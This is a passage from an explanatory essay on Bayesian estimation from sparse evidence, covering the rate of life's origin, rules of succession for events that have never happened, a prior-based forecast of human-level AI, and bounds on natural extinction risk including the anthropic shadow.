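The 9% also depends on the floor. A floor of 0.001 corresponds to life on about one star in 200, if each star has one Earth-like planet. If the floor is instead 10⁻¹¹, or roughly one origin of life per galaxy, the same data lower the probability that λ is below 1 from 79% to 24%. With a floor of 10⁻²², or one origin in the observable universe, they lower it from 88% to 38%.

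### A prior that nobody noticed

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common …?*, had been much more confident. They concluded, at the 95% confidence level, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced this confidence to a prior they had not noticed they were using. They had divided time into equal periods and given life a chance *q* of arising in each, and their result implied a uniform prior on *q*. Brewer points out that such a prior gives almost no weight to values of *q* like one in a million.

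*What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?* presents the calculation as a lottery with *N* draws, in which Earth won on the first. The 13% figure assumes two draws, meaning that life could have taken twice as long to arise as it did. A uniform prior gives a 95% probability that *q*, the chance of winning each draw, is above 5%. If it is, the chance of winning within two draws is above 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The prior therefore implies, without any geological evidence, that life arises on more than 10% of these planets, with 95% confidence. Life's early start on Earth raised this from 10% to 13%.

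With ten draws, the same prior gives a bound of 40% and the data raise it to 85%, so the evidence raises the bound more when life could have taken much longer. Even then, the prior rather than the data excludes very small values.

Brewer replaced the uniform prior with one that is log-uniform in the average wait for life, with no upper limit. The best-supported wait was about as long as the wait on Earth, which he took to be 250 million years. But the posterior curve levels off above zero for long waits, and its peak is only about six times as high as its value for an endless wait. Without an upper limit, the area under the curve is infinite, so no 95% bound exists. If life is so rare that it arose only here, he says, we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see it start this early. On his figures, the chance is about 6%.

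Lineweaver and Davis had recognized a different weakness. In *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, they wrote that their result depended most critically on the assumption that our existence did not require life to start quickly. That assumption fails if evolution usually takes most of a planet's habitable lifetime.

### Removing the assumption about evolution

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how much time evolution needs. Raising that figure from 1 billion years to 3.1 billion in their optimistic case, with nothing else changed, would cut the ratio from 15 to 4.5. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping instead treats the speed of evolution as a second unknown. He uses one rate for the origin of life and another for the evolution of intelligent observers, and requires both to happen while Earth is habitable.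 He puts that period at about 5.3 billion years, from the first oceans to the expected end of plant life 0.9 billion years from now.

He then compares two extremes, one in which life starts almost at once and one in which it hardly ever starts. The assumption least favorable to a fast start is that intelligence evolves very slowly, and it makes the comparison simple enough to do by hand. Let *T* be the habitable period and *t* the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life.

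If both steps are very slow, but both happened to fit into the habitable period, then every pair of waiting times that fits is equally probable. These pairs fill a triangle of area *T*²/2. Earth's record places our pair somewhere in a square of area *t*², so the probability of the record is 2*t*²/*T*². If life starts at once, only the wait for intelligence is left to chance, and the probability of the record is *t*/*T*. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of

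*T* / (2*t*)

(The square has to fit inside the triangle. For the oldest undisputed fossils it slightly overshoots, and Kipping uses a longer formula that gives nearly the same number.)

Those fossils give a ratio of at least 2.8 in favor of a fast start, and the disputed carbon gives at least 8.7. If intelligence typically evolves faster, an early start was less necessary for our existence, so it is better evidence that life starts easily. When Kipping averaged over the unknown speed of evolution, the 2.8 rose to 3.11 with a Jeffreys prior and 3.14 with a uniform prior.

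The latest version is Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025). (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from nonliving matter.) It uses a better date from Moody and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the last common ancestor of all present life lived 4.2 billion years ago. They compared ancient duplicated genes and calibrated the rate of change against fossils and isotopes. Their date makes *t* about 0.204 billion years, and 5.304/(2 × 0.204) is 13.

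Kipping shows that several objections do not lower this number much. It rises to 15 if the biosphere's remaining lifetime is twice what he assumed, and stays at about 10 or above even if an unknown civilization already existed during the Cambrian explosion, 535 million years ago. It is more sensitive to the date of the ancestor. The formula gives about 8 at one end of the 95% interval for that date and about 36 at the other.

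That date may also be wrong, as Kipping acknowledges. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, the reconstructed ancestor already had a primitive immune system and lived among other microbes. If the date is right, life must have begun well before it, which strengthens the case for a fast start. But the presence of such a complex organism within about 200 million years of the first oceans is also a reason to doubt the date. Without it, the ratio falls back to 8.7 if the carbon came from living things, or to 3.8 if the best evidence is the 3.7-billion-year-old structures from Greenland.

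### Whether 13 is a lot

Kipping calls a likelihood ratio of 13 strong evidence because it passes a conventional threshold of 10. Spiegel and Turner had already found a ratio of 15 in their optimistic case, which also had life starting within 0.2 billion years, but they called the evidence inconclusive. The two analyses find similar likelihood ratios for an early start but differ over whether to emphasize that ratio or the posterior.

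Kipping's ratio does not depend on anyone's prior, which is an advance, but he also describes it as the odds in favor of a fast start. It equals those odds only for someone who began at even odds. Evidence with a ratio of 13 would move Anna's probability for a claim from 1% to about 12%, and Ben's from 30% to 85%. With the older ratio of 8.7, they would have reached 8% and 79%, so the threshold of 10 has no special importance for either of them.

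The ratio doesn't depend on the prior because Kipping compares only the two extreme rates, each of which gives a definite prediction. He leaves out moderate rates because he expects the outcome to occur either nearly always or hardly ever, as with Jaynes's beakers. The figure of 13 is less informative for a reader who takes moderate rates seriously.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that Brewer's formula and a simplified version of Kipping's are compatible. Brewer's counts only the date at which life started, while Kipping's also counts the date at which observers appeared. They add a factor for the fact that anyone exists at all:

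1 − e^(−*N*λ*T*)

Here *N* is the number of habitable planets in the universe. This factor lowers the likelihood only when λ is so small that the universe would probably contain no life. With a million planets that each stay habitable for 10 billion years, λ would have to be below about 10⁻⁷ per billion years. The true number of planets is probably much larger, which would make the threshold even lower, so the flat stretch of the likelihood ends only at extremely low rates. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities.

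### Which new evidence would help

Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, simulated the effect of new evidence on the posterior under a log-uniform prior. They measured how far it would shift after the discovery of earlier fossils, laboratory experiments that fail to create life, or a survey of Earth-like planets around other stars.

Earlier fossils can only raise the lower limit on the rate, and sometimes they don't do even that. If λ cannot exceed 1 per billion years for some other reason, then moving the start of life from 100 million to 10 million years after the oceans formed makes the record about ten times less probable under every allowed rate, so the likelihood ratios between those rates hardly change. Failed experiments lower the upper limit on λ, if they reproduce the early Earth well enough to count. Only the survey can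 set both limits. If it found life on 30% of a large sample of planets about 5 billion years old, the rate would have to be near 0.07 per billion years.

Even one more independent example of life would help a great deal. Spiegel and Turner consider the case in which life arose independently on Mars, within half a billion years and at the same underlying rate as on Earth. Our existence doesn't depend on life on a second planet, so the Martian likelihood is 1 − e^(−0.5λ), with no denominator to cancel the effect of a low rate. Martian life would therefore favor a rate of 1 over a rate of 0.001 by almost 800 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for Earth's early start.

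The next table gives the probability that λ is below 1 per billion years, under log-uniform priors with three different floors.

| Floor on λ | Prior | After Earth's early start | After independent life on Mars as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% | 1% |
| 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% | 1% |

In the last column, the floor no longer matters. This is what it looks like when data overwhelm a prior.

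### What a fast start leaves open about other planets

Even if the date of the common ancestor is correct and life does start quickly under the conditions of the early Earth, those conditions might be very rare. Kipping gives this caveat in both papers, and it limits the result more than any dispute over dates. The number of planets with life depends on how many places are suitable as well as on how readily life starts in them.

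Planets that look suitable may also have different rates. One in a million might have an unusual mineral that makes life arise at a rate of 10 per billion years, while the others never produce life. Every observer would then live on a planet with the mineral, and most would find that life began there within 200 million years. They could correctly infer that their own planet was a good place for life to start, but they would be badly wrong to apply its rate to the others. Spiegel and Turner warn that Earth's rate is probably biased upwards for this reason.

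The early appearance of microbes is also weak evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Kipping's 2020 analysis favors the view that intelligent observers would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun, but with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, which should barely change anyone's estimate.

### When more of the same data cannot help

A quantity is partially identified if the available data limit it to a range but don't determine where in that range it lies. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 residents answer a survey, and 9 of them report a burglary. If nothing is known about the other 10, the number of victims is somewhere between 9 and 19. Interviewing the same 90 people again will not narrow that range. Anyone who estimates 10 victims has assumed that the people who did not answer were burgled at the same rate as those who did.

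Low rates of life's origin have the same problem. If we knew that λ was below 0.1 per billion years, we could not use life's early start on Earth to narrow it further, except that our existence sets a lower limit far below that. More precise dating would not help. If geologists proved that life began within 20 million years rather than 200 million, the likelihood ratio between very high and very low rates would rise from 15 to 150, but the likelihood would stay just as flat across the low rates. Narrowing λ within that range takes a different kind of evidence, such as a survey of other planets. Until we have such evidence, an estimate should report the range separately from the prior used within it.

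### Checking other estimates

The same checks work on any estimate that combines a prior with little data. The first is to plot the prior and the posterior on the same axes, preferably as cumulative probability, the total probability below each value. In Spiegel and Turner's cumulative plot, two of the three posteriors almost exactly matched their priors. This was hard to see when they plotted probability densities, because all three curves jumped by about a factor of ten near a rate of 0.5, so the data seemed to have mattered a lot every time.

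The next check is to vary both the scale and the bounds of the prior. Lowering the ceiling on a uniform prior from 1,000 to 500 would have left the optimistic conclusion unchanged without testing it, because both versions put nearly all their probability on high rates. Switching to a log-uniform prior showed that the conclusion depended on the prior, and so did lowering the floor. If a conclusion changes under a prior that a reasonable critic might choose, the data are not enough to establish it.

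Finally, the estimator should report the likelihood ratio separately from the posterior and name the two values it compares. "High rates against low rates" is too vague, because the ratio then depends on how the prior spreads its probability within each group. In the optimistic case, the ratio is 15 between the two extreme rates, but it can be anywhere from 6 to 10 between rates above 1 and rates below 1.

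A usable report on life's early start might read: "If the common ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, Earth's record is at least 13 times more probable if life starts almost at once than if it hardly ever starts. We began with even odds between the two, so we now give the first 93%." A reader who began by giving the first 1% can calculate that they should now give it about 12%, and see that the remaining disagreement is about the prior.

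## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

The simplest evidence about an event that has never happened is the length of time in which it could have happened but didn't. Suppose a dam has stood for 80 years without failing, and the town below it wants to know the chance that it will fail in the next 50. The 80 years are evidence because a dam with a high yearly chance of failing would probably have failed by now. The usual rules for turning such a record into a probability are simple enough to apply by hand, and they give answers from about 0.5% to 38%.

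### The rule of succession

Treat each year as a trial in which the dam fails with the same unknown probability *p*. A convenient family of priors for *p* is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), with

density ∝ *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the chance that the dam fails in its first year. A clean year, meaning one without a failure, has a probability of 1 − *p*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by 1 − *p*. That adds 1 to *b* and leaves *a* alone. After *n* clean years the distribution is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the chance of a failure in the next year is

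*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore works like imaginary earlier data with *a* failures and *b* clean years. Statisticians call *a* the number of virtual successes because they use "success" to mean that the event occurred, even if the event is a disaster.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, which has *a* = *b* = 1 and gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). He applied this result, called the rule of succession, to the sunrise. Someone who had seen the sun rise on *n* days, and knew nothing else about the universe, should give that probability to the sun not rising tomorrow. The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = 1/2 and gives 1/(2*n* + 2), or about half as much.

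Haldane's prior has *a* = *b* = 0, so the formula gives 0/*n*. The estimated chance of failure is therefore zero after a single clean year. That year removes the infinite area under Haldane's curve near *p* = 1 but leaves the infinite area near *p* = 0, which outweighs the finite area elsewhere. Setting a floor on *p* gives a usable answer, but the answer depends on the floor. After 80 clean years, the chance of a failure in the next 50 years is 5.5% with a floor of one in a million and 2.2% with a floor of one in a trillion.

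### Eighty clean years and the next fifty

To get the chance for a longer period, multiply the chances of getting through each year, adding each clean year to the record along the way. Under Laplace's rule, the dam's chance of surviving another 50 years is

81/82 × 82/83 × … × 130/131 = 81/131 ≈ 62%

which leaves 38% for a failure. A tempting shortcut is to hold next year's chance of 1/82 fixed for all 50 years. That gives 46%, because it ignores what the town would learn from each further clean year.

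The table compares the Laplace and Jeffreys priors with a third prior, which has one virtual success (*a* = 1, *b* = 999) and gives the dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in its first year.

| Prior | Chance of failure in the first year | Chance of 80 clean years | Chance of failure in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 1.2% | 38.2% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 6.3% | 21.5% |
| 1 in 1,000, one virtual success | 0.1% | 93% | 4.4% |

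The dam's record is the same in all three rows, so the factor-of-nine difference in the last column comes entirely from the priors.

The record can still count against a prior, as the third column shows. Eighty years without the event are 75 times more probable under the 1 in 1,000 prior than under Laplace's, so someone who began with even odds between the two should now give Laplace's a weight of about 1.3%. The weighted average of their forecasts gives a 4.9% chance of the event in the next 50 years.

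But the record does not determine how far below Laplace's 50% the first-year chance should be. A prior with a first-year chance of one in a million makes 80 years without the event almost certain, while a prior with a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives them a probability of 93%, so the likelihood ratio between the two is only 1.08. Yet the chance of the event in the next 50 years is 0.005% under the first prior and 4.4% under the second. Life's early start on Earth cannot separate low rates from very low ones because the likelihood is nearly flat there too.

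All of these numbers depend on the yearly chance staying constant. If the dam is aging, its early years without a failure are weaker evidence about the next 50. If a failure would have killed everyone who could have recorded it, as human extinction would, the estimate must also account for the selection effect.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula that they credit to the statistician Hanley. If none of *n* patients had a complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about

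3/*n*

The formula approximates the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* as roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For the dam, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75% a year.

If the yearly chance were above 3.75%, fewer than 5% of such dams would survive 80 years. The rule gives only this upper bound, not a best estimate, so the town would be badly misled if it compounded 3.75% over 50 years and announced an 85% chance of disaster.

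The rule of three needs no prior because it does not give the probability that the yearly chance is below its limit, although people often read the 95% that way. Suppose an engineer started out 99% sure that the dam's yearly chance of failure was 5%, and gave the remaining 1% to the dam being unbreakable. A dam with a yearly chance of 5% has a 1.7% chance of lasting 80 years. After seeing the dam last that long, she should still be 62% sure that its yearly chance is 5%, which is above the rule's limit.

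Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, agree that 3/*n* is a worst case and propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate. For the dam this gives 0.5% a year, slightly less than the Jeffreys estimate. In one of their examples, a national audit found that faster treatment could have prevented one in every 100 sepsis deaths. A hospital then changes its procedures and sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the new procedures reduced the risk.

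That conclusion is much too strong. A hospital that had changed nothing and still had a 1% risk would see 50 patients without a preventable death about 60% of the time. Even if the new procedures prevented every such death, the likelihood ratio in their favor would be only 1.65. The apparent improvement from 1% to 0.8% comes almost entirely from the formula, which gives 0.8% whenever 50 trials produce no events.

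### Counting in years or in days

Before any data, Laplace's rule gives the dam a 50% chance of failing in its first year. If we count in days instead, the rule gives a 50% chance of failing on the first day and a 1/366 chance of getting through all 365, so the chance of failing in the first year becomes 99.7%. As with the cube factory, the result depends on which quantity we give a uniform prior, in this case the daily or the yearly chance of failure.

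*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

The choice of time unit matters less as the record gets longer. With the dam's 80-year record, Laplace's rule gives 36% for the next 50 years when counting in decades, 38.2% in years and 38.5% in days. The choice between Laplace's prior and the 1 in 1,000 prior still changes the answer ninefold.

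Sevilla and Erdil remove the unit altogether. They replace the chance per trial with a rate λ, and start from a log-uniform prior on λ with no bounds, because that prior stays the same when the unit of time changes. If *S* events have occurred in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is then

(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*)

With no events, *S* is 0 and the formula gives 1 for every future period, however long. This is the failure of Haldane's prior again, for the same reason. They repair it by adding one virtual success, so that for zero events

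chance of no event in the next *t* years = 1/(1 + *t*/*T*) = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

For the dam, the formula gives an 80/130 chance of no failure, and so a 38.5% chance of failure. The same formula follows from Laplace's rule when the trials become infinitely short, and also from a weak version of Solomonoff's simplicity prior. It is easy to remember because it always gives an even chance that the event will happen within a period as long as the record so far.

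Adding the virtual success turns the log-uniform prior into a uniform prior on λ, which Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge makes low rates artificially unlikely. They recommend their rule only as a replacement for Laplace's, and warn that it gives poor guidance when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. One day after the dam opens, the rule gives it a 50% chance of failing by the next day and a 99.7% chance of failing within a year. This forecast doesn't depend on the unit of time, but someone who knows anything about dams should still ignore it at that point.

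### Using what people knew at the start

The main objection to Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys prior and Epoch's rule is that they usually overstate the chance of an event that has never happened. Most such events looked unlikely before anyone started counting, and the rules don't use that information. For example, they leave out the fact that no engineer would build a dam with an even chance of failing in its first year.

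If 100 cases have all gone the same way, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all doing so too. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan discussed this result in 1847, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. He thought the deduction was correct but clashed with everyone's judgment, because people bring other knowledge to the question. In his view, the rule gives the minimum confidence we should have that a pattern will continue, and other knowledge can raise that confidence.

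The usual defense, that a long record outweighs the prior, holds if the record is long compared with the wait people expected at the start. Someone who gave the dam a 1 in 10 chance of failing in its first year would now put the chance of failure in the next 50 years at 36%, close to Laplace's 38%. But if they had started at 1 in 1,000, it would take some 9,000 clean years for Laplace's estimate of the next year's chance to come within about 10% of theirs, and few of the events people worry about have a record that long.

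A better reply keeps the formula and replaces the 50%. If the first-trial chance is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance at the next trial after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The town can estimate the first-year chance from the records of similar dams. The choice of time unit then barely affects the forecast, because a 1% chance over the first decade can be converted into a yearly or daily chance. The forecast is only as good as the first-year figure, but the town can at least debate that figure using evidence about dams.

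What people knew at the start can also raise the estimate. If the builders knew that the foundation had cracked, 50% might have been too low.

### A forecast of human-level AI

The best-known use of this method is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that estimates when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the cost of paying a human. He asked what someone should believe if they knew how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet produced AGI, but knew nothing about how close it was.

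AI research began in 1956 at a workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI arrives in the 16 years to the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. His "semi-informative" priors replace Laplace's fixed choices with four inputs.

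The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research would succeed. Davidson compared AGI with several groups of past cases, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. The estimates ranged from about 1/300 to 1/50, with a lower bound of 1/3,000. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called each supporting argument fairly weak.

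He chose the number of virtual successes by asking how much a run of failures should lower the estimated chance of success. If the first-year chance is 1/100, then 50 years of failure reduce it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/105 with ten. He thought the first reduction was much too large and the last much too small, so he used between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

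He mainly used 1956 as the start of the record. He also tried 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as a human brain first became affordable, on the theory that earlier failures provide little evidence about AI with adequate hardware.

The last input is the definition of a trial. Besides a calendar year, Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, and as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. Research effort and training computation were both growing fast, so these definitions gave many more trials in the years before 2036.

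The next table compares the chance of AGI in a 16-year period before and after counting the 64 failures, using his calendar-year version with one virtual success. This is the same check used for life's early start.

| First-year chance | Chance within 16 years, before counting any failures | Chance by the end of 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
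| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

In Davidson's preferred range, 64 years of failure to build AGI hardly changed the estimate, and he rightly concluded that this failure is not strong evidence that AGI is far away. Anyone who used the calendar-year version to give AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

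The other inputs matter less as long as each trial is a calendar year. With a first-year chance of 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes lowers the 4.2% estimate to 3.6%, and starting the record in 2000 raises it to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, would lower it to 0.22%, but that treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the result was about 3%.

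Changing the definition of a trial had a larger effect. His central estimate was 4% when he measured trials in calendar years, 8% when he used research effort, and 15% when he used computation. The 15% also relied on speculative comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, some of which start counting trials late and so leave out most of the failures.

To combine these versions, Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and said so. (The summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his preferred first-trial probability as 4%. That is the calendar-year forecast for 2036, and the input was 1/300.)

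### What a count of failures leaves out

Davidson said one weakness of the method was that it left out evidence about how close AGI was and how fast it was approaching. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI.

Since then, the omission has mattered in the other direction. If each year from 2021 to 2025 counts as one more failure, and the first-year chance is 1/300, the calendar-year estimate for the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, mostly because fewer years remain. Over the same period, AI went from GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs, to systems that can do hours of skilled programming on their own. Few people who followed this progress would have become less confident that AGI would arrive by 2036, but the estimate falls with each year that passes without AGI because the method uses no other evidence.

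Counting computation instead of years accounts for some of what happened, but those inputs also became outdated. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson conservatively assumed that the most expensive training run would reach $100 million by 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Faster spending means more trials before 2036, which raises the forecast, but the method still counts every larger system that falls short of AGI as a failure, no matter how much it can do.

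The remedy is to use the count as a prior and update it on the evidence it left out. If the progress since 2020 were ten times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 2.9% would become 23%. The ratio of ten is invented, and a defensible one is hard to choose. But choosing one requires weighing evidence about AI, while the 2.9% mostly reflects a judgment about how long ambitious research projects take.

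### Leaving room for "never"

Laplace's rule also implies that any event that can happen eventually will. After *n* trials without the event, the chance that the next *m* trials also pass without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. That may be reasonable for the failure of a dam, but not for an exception to a possible law of nature or mathematics. Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Laplace's rule still gives zero probability that it holds for every even number.

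Haldane proposed an alternative in 1932, which Wagenmakers and colleagues think later writers on the rule of succession entirely forgot. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the event never happening, so that *p* is exactly 0, and spreads the other 1/2 uniformly over all values of *p*. If the event never happens, *n* clean trials are certain. Under the uniform prior, their probability is 1/(*n* + 1). The likelihood ratio in favor of "never" is therefore *n* + 1, and its probability rises from 1/2 to

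(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The event can happen at the next trial only if "never" is false, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). If "never" is false, Laplace's rule gives the event a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) at that trial, so the overall chance is 1/(*n* + 2)². After 80 years without the event, the probability that it will never happen is 98.8%, and the chance that it happens in the next 50 years is 0.47%, compared with 38% under Laplace's rule.

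Haldane was right to leave room for "never", but 98.8% confidence in it is a lot to draw from 80 years. The result depends on starting "never" at a probability of 50%. With a starting probability of 10%, the chance of the event in the next 50 years is 3.8%, and with 1%, it is 21%.

How much the probability of "never" rises depends just as much on the alternative. It rose so much because the only alternative was a uniform prior, under which the event was likely to happen almost at once. If the alternative is the prior with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the same 80 years raise the probability of "never" only from 50% to 52%, and the chance of the event in the next 50 years is 2.1%. Similarly, Davidson gives a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and 64 years of failure raise it to about 12% when the alternative is his calendar-year prior of 1/300.

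## Estimating natural and nuclear risks from related evidence

If a dam has stood for eighty years without failing, we can rule out that it fails about once a decade, but we can't tell whether its yearly chance of failure is one in a thousand or one in a million. Humanity's record of surviving natural dangers is at least 2,500 times longer, so it rules out much more. For some dangers, scientists can also study smaller versions of the event, other planets, or near misses. Even with all this evidence, part of the estimate still depends on the prior, and an estimator needs to know which part.

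### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Judging by fossils from Ethiopia, anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked what this implies about the chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant yearly rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is

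e^(−μ*t*)

At an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species has about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance is under one in a million. Someone who believes the rate is that high has to believe our ancestors were about as lucky as a person who correctly calls twenty coin tosses in a row. At one in a billion, the chance of surviving that long is 99.98%.

Like the rule of three, these figures give only a ceiling on the rate, not a best estimate, which requires a prior. The table shows the calculation for three priors on the yearly rate, each with an upper limit of 1 in 100.

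| Prior on the yearly rate | Chance of extinction in a century, before the record | After 200,000 years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 37% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Log-uniform, floor of one in a billion | 4.9% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Log-uniform, floor of one in a trillion | 3.5% | 1 in 30,000 |

The record cuts every estimate by a factor of between 700 and 1,000. The upper limit also stops mattering. Raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would leave the last column unchanged, because 200,000 years of survival rule out rates that high. But the estimates remain about as far apart as they were, with the highest now 15 times the lowest. The likelihood is nearly flat below about one in a million a year, so the difference between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 30,000 still comes from the prior.

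Counting the roughly 2 million years that the genus *Homo* has existed would lower the upper bound on the extinction rate. The rate with a 10% likelihood would drop to 1 in 870,000 per year. This assumes that earlier species such as *Homo erectus* faced the same risks we do, and that their survival counts as ours. We can check the result against other species. After correcting for gaps in the fossil record, researchers put the median lifespan of a hominin species at about 970,000 years. At a constant extinction rate, that implies about a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction per century. The highest mammal estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite implies about 1 in 5,600 per century. Both figures fall inside the range in the table.

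### Why the ceiling does not cover new technology

The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed constant or become smaller over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so their record is about 80 years long, and newer technologies have even shorter ones. Under the same formula, an 80-year record has a 10% likelihood at a rate of 1 in 35 a year, compared with 1 in 87,000 for the 200,000-year record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear war, man-made climate change, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence from their bound for this reason.

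Some dangers are partly old and partly new. A natural disease can now cross the world by air, so the survival of scattered bands of hunters doesn't show that we would survive it. The bound is still useful because it shows how much modern conditions would have to add to the risk. A claim that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year implies that modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold, even if it started at the highest rate that our ancestors' survival allows. That may be true, but the claim needs an explanation of what caused the increase.

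### The anthropic shadow

A well-known objection to this reasoning is that if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to count the years, so perhaps we were bound to find a record without extinction however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase of *Anthropic Shadow* for the region of history that we could never find in our own past.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and kills everyone 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 inhabited planets, the eruption would strike 500, and people would survive it on 50 of those. Geologists would then exist on 550 planets and find a layer of ash on only 50 of them, or about 9%. If they took that share as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be 5.5 times too low. If the eruption always killed everyone, no geologist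 would find ash, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly have wiped us out.

The problem would be most serious for events that could destroy everything. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) look for evidence that would still exist if Earth had been destroyed. In 4.6 billion years, none of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. We would probably be here to notice if one had, so their survival is evidence that such events are rare.

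This argument does not cover one possible catastrophe. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, it could decay into a lower one, and a bubble of the new state would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming or observe a planet it had already destroyed, so Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation as evidence. If such bubbles were common, almost all surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculate with 99.9% confidence that such events are on average at least 1.1 billion years apart.

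*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply to the short version of their paper in *Nature*, objects that Earth's formation date cannot limit estimates of the rate of catastrophes in general. The objection is right about catastrophes that destroy only existing planets. Hostile robots that colonize inhabited planets, for example, would presumably not wait for billions of years where a planet might form, so a late-forming planet would be as safe from them as an early one. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument does work for vacuum decay, which would destroy the whole region in which a planet could form, and the longer version of their paper uses it mainly for that.

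### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that none of these workarounds is necessary, because survival is ordinary evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, both studying Earth's eruptions. Martians face no danger of extinction, so Jill would have been around to record the end of life on Earth. She and Jack have the same geological evidence, and both know that people on Earth are still alive. If Jill may conclude that deadly eruptions are rare, then so may Jack. He could not have observed his own extinction, but that doesn't change what his evidence supports.

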